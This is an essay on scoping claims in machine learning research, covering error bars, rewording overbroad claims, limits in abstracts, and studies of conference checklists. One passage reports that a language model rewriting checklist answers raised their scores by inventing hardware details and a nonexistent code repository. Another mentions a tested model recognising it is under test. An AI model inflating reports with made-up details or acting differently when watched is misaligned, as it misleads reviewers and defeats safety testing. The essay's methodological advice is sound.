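|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Fixed | A and B | Not applicable |
| Seed | Random | 3 per dataset | Standard deviation of 2.2 points |
| Dataset | Random | 3 | +5, +2 and −1 points |
| Language model | Random | 1 | Unknown |
| Prompt format | Random | 1 | Unknown |

The most serious problem is in the last two rows, because the study used only one model and one prompt format. Researchers can't estimate variation from a single value, so no error bar for this study can cover other models or prompts. The researchers can either test more of each or treat both as fixed, naming them in the paper and limiting the claim to them.

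The 95% interval for A's average lead depends on whether researchers treat the three datasets as fixed or random. If the datasets are fixed and the seed noise is the same on each, the interval is about 0.2 to 3.8 points. If they are random, it is −5.5 to +9.5 points. The evidence therefore favours A on these three datasets but leaves open whether A is better on others.

The claim also depends on several assumptions. The researchers must have tuned B as carefully as A and chosen the datasets before they saw any results. Neither method's training data must contain the test questions or close equivalents, or at least A's must not contain more of them than B's. The questions must also require reasoning. One sentence of evidence may be enough for the simpler assumptions, such as a statement that both methods got 20 tuning trials. The assumption about reasoning needs more, such as a check that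 A's lead shrinks on questions that only require recalling a fact.

It is hard to say what would refute "A improves reasoning". If A lost to B on a fourth dataset, the researchers could reply that A helps on average. If it lost on average over twenty more, they could reply that those datasets don't really test reasoning. By contrast, the claim that A does better than B on average on the three named datasets would be in serious doubt if another team repeated the training with many new seeds and B had the higher average.

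### Rewriting "A improves reasoning"

With the evidence they have, the researchers could write:

> On three reasoning datasets, training one language model with A instead of B raised its accuracy by 2 points on average over three seeds. The effect ranged from −1 to +5 points, so we can't tell whether A would help on other datasets.

This version refers to accuracy, which the researchers measured, instead of reasoning, which they didn't. It also gives the range, which shows that A may be very useful for some kinds of question. The average alone would hide this. If seed noise is the same on all three datasets, it is too small to explain the 5-point lead, even after a correction for testing on three datasets.

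Now suppose that the researchers test twelve datasets with three seeds each and again find a mean lead of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is 3/√12, or 0.87, and the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.2. They could write:

> A raised one language model's accuracy by an average of 2 points (95% interval across datasets: 0.1 to 3.9) on twelve reasoning datasets we selected before training. A did worse than B on three of them.

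This narrowly supports the claim that A is better on average for datasets of this type. It doesn't establish that A is usually better, because nine wins out of twelve are compatible with a true win rate from 47% to 91%, by the Wilson interval. The claim about the average also depends on the twelve datasets being unrelated. If A's leads on them had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval for the average lead would include zero. The researchers should therefore say where the datasets came from.

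If they had trained only one model with each method, on the second dataset, they could write:

> A model trained with A answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for a model trained with B. We trained each model once, so we don't know whether the method caused the difference.

Here the claim is about two finished models. With the seed noise in the example, A would lead by at least 2 points about 19% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. Researchers who can do only one large run can support a stronger claim by measuring the seed noise on a smaller model, as Monea and colleagues did, and stating that they assume similar noise at the larger size.

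### Rewriting a safety claim

Suppose that testers give a chatbot a password, ask for it in 300 different ways and never get it. They might report that the model "does not reveal passwords". By the 3/n bound, a better version is:

> In 300 independent trials with ordinary English requests, this version of the model never revealed the password. With 95% confidence, it reveals the password in at most 1% of such requests.

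A single leaked password would disprove the first claim. The second allows for occasional leaks, but it would be in doubt if another team ran 300 new trials of the same kind and saw seven or more leaks, because a true rate of 1% would produce that many only about 3% of the time.

The testers should also list their assumptions next to the number. They should explain how they know the grader detects leaked passwords, including ones the model spells backwards or translates. They should also say how much the 300 requests differed from one another and report any sign that the model recognised the test. The phrase "ordinary English requests" has to stay in the sentence because the bound covers only those requests.

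A government agency deciding whether to use the chatbot may find 1% far too high. The original claim would have hidden that from it.

### Limits in the title and the abstract

Authors often put qualifications in a limitations section near the end of the paper. Many readers never get that far, and people who read only a chatbot's summary may see an even broader claim. A limitation that changes the meaning of the main claim therefore belongs in the same sentence as the claim, or the next one.

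A review of 152 studies of medical prediction models, cited in the appendix to *REFORMS*, found recommendations that went beyond their evidence. Eighty-six of the studies recommended using their model in clinical practice, but 74 of those 86 contained no test of the model on outside data. Saying on the last page that such a test is still needed would do little to offset the recommendation.

Smith and colleagues report that some medical journals require limitations in the abstract. Abstracts have little space, and the study's participants often didn't know which limitations to put first. One suggested starting with those that have the most severe known impact. For the invented paper, this would be the loss on the third dataset, because a firm with similar documents that didn't know about the loss might switch to a method that makes its results worse.

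A finding can also include the conditions under which it holds. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* specifies in its abstract which kinds of data suit deep learning and which don't, in about as much space as it would take to name a single winner.

Titles need the same care, since they are what people see in search results. "Method A improves reasoning in language models" claims much more than results on three datasets can support. "Comparing methods A and B on three reasoning datasets" is duller but accurate. With the twelve datasets, the researchers could use "Method A raises average accuracy on twelve reasoning datasets".

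Organisations that publish scores can also state the limits of their evidence. NIST did so before it had any scores. When it announced a new programme for testing AI models, it warned against overinterpreting the early results because the first version would have relatively few datasets and tasks, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Whether checklists work

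*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), the largest study of a checklist in machine learning, analysed 10,405 sets of answers that authors gave when they submitted papers to four language research conferences in 2020 and 2021. These authors had to say whether their papers included details such as the number of runs, but they could answer no.

Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018 to see whether the checklist had changed anything. Eight of the ten items they could compare had become more common. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because authors may say yes too readily. At NeurIPS 2019, for example, 38.8% of submissions reported that code was available, but the share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. After the initial rise, the answers hardly changed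 from one conference to the next.

Authors reported the exact number of training and evaluation runs in 58.9% of submissions, and summary statistics such as a mean or an error bar in 37.1%. The 37.1% figure depends heavily on how the question was worded. Two conferences asked for a rather technical statistic about the hyperparameter search, and 24% and 32% of authors said yes. The other two accepted any summary statistic, and 51% and 45% said yes.

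Papers that reported these statistics had a slightly lower acceptance rate than average, so these data provide no evidence that reporting the spread of results helps a paper get accepted. The lower rate doesn't mean that reviewers dislike error bars, because papers with and without them may differ in other ways.

About 6% of authors answered yes to every item. Their papers had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were just trying to get through the form. Most reviewers at the two conferences that asked for feedback still found the answers useful, but only 17% found them very useful.

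In 2024, NeurIPS offered authors an assistant, based on GPT-4, that compared their checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements. Authors submitted 234 papers to it, and Goldberg and colleagues surveyed them afterwards. About 70% of those who responded said they would change something. The most common plan, from 14 authors, was to improve the explanations in the checklist itself. Six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. The abstract or introduction, the limitations, and the standard errors were each mentioned by at most two authors.

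The assistant also found something to improve in at least eight of the 15 answers for every paper, so its criticism did little to separate careful authors from careless ones. Goldberg and colleagues had another language model rewrite the explanations without changing the papers. The average score went up on 14 of the 15 questions, even though some of the new explanations described hardware that the paper never mentioned or linked to a code repository that didn't exist.

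These studies suggest that checklists can get authors to report more details. De Wynter concluded that conference checklists curb some bad habits but can't ensure rigour by themselves. There is much less evidence that checklists make claims narrower. The language checklist had no question about scope, and hardly any users of the NeurIPS assistant planned to change their abstracts. A better test would be to take papers from before and after a checklist appeared, hide their dates, and have experts judge how far each abstract goes beyond the experiments.

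### Ritual answers and empty hedges

One objection to all such rules is that authors will follow them without thinking. The question about claims makes this easy. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* answers "Yes" and refers to two of its sections. The paper does limit its claims carefully, but authors who hadn't done so could give the same answer.

Limitations sections can also become a formality. They help a reader only when they explain how a limitation affects the conclusions. Smith and colleagues cite a description of three common styles: some authors apologize to reviewers for their work's limitations, others mention a limitation only to dismiss it, and a few explain how it affects their conclusions.

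Part of the reason is that researchers fear rejection. More than half of the participants in the *REAL ML* interviews worried that admitting limitations would make it more likely. One said that a paper could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another admitted that researchers want to overemphasise how general their work is because reviewers value generality. These are the impressions of a small group, some of whom volunteered through social media, and they don't show how reviewers behave. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to punish honesty about limitations, but an author can't know whether a particular reviewer will follow that instruction.

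Another risk is that authors will hedge everything. "A may improve reasoning" and "our results may not generalise" are almost impossible to refute and would fit nearly any paper. One participant who looked at a list of seven types of limitation said they all applied to "all ML work". If so, readers learn nothing about a particular study from such a list.

A useful statement of a limitation gives details specific to the study, such as "We tested only three datasets, and A lost on one." The step of naming a result that would refute the claim also helps prevent empty hedges, because it is hard to think of such a result if the claim is only that A "may" be better.

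### The cost of more runs

None of the six steps requires more experiments. This matters to researchers with little money, who sometimes object that strict standards would exclude them. A group that can afford only one run can still publish it, with a claim about that run. It would have to pay for more experiments only to support a broader claim.

Testing on more datasets can take fewer extra training runs than it seems. The invented study took 18 runs. Twelve datasets would take 72 runs with three seeds for each method, but only 24 with one seed. Given the variation in the example, a typical interval from those 24 runs would be about −0.2 to +4.2 points, only slightly wider than with 72 runs and far narrower than −5.5 to +9.5. The researchers would still have to find and prepare nine more datasets, which may take more work than the extra runs.

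A stronger form of this objection is that science needs bold ideas before anyone can test them fully. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines make room for these with a category called "Concept & Feasibility", for papers whose ideas are too large to validate in one study. Reviewers must still check that the claims have strong support. The invented paper could therefore state the hope that A will lead to better reasoning in general, and explain why, as long as it doesn't present this as a result.

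### Claiming too little

Authors can also claim too little. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the language researcher Samuel Bowman warned that attempts to counter hype about AI can understate what current systems do. A typical mistake is to cite the failures of an old or weak model as if they applied to the best ones. As the shelf-life study showed, even an accurate report of a failure can soon be out of date. Bowman argued that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility and leaves people less prepared for the harm that more capable systems could do.

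Strictly speaking, a claim like "language models can't do this" is too broad. It looks modest only because it is negative, and the same procedure can correct it. In the invented results, the interval for A's lead runs from −5.5 to +9.5. Because that includes a gain of nine points, a sceptic can't conclude from it that A doesn't help. To show that the average effect is practically zero, say within one point either way, the researchers would need nearly 40 datasets with the same variation. Until then, they can only say that they don't know whether A helps.

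Too many warnings can also do harm. Two participants interviewed by Smith and colleagues said their advisers had told them they listed too many limitations. Some junior researchers linked this habit to a lack of confidence, for instance because English wasn't their first language. Another participant objected to speculative limitations in general and compared them to health warnings for pregnant women that lasted for decades before anybody checked whether there was a risk. This is a good reason to separate limitations the experiments revealed, such as the loss on the third dataset, from conditions nobody has tested.

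NeurIPS requires authors whose main result is negative to analyse why the experiment didn't work. Li and Ni did so when Llama-3.2-3B scored badly on school science questions, and found that the low score depended on the prompt format. Without that check, they might have reported that the model knows little science.
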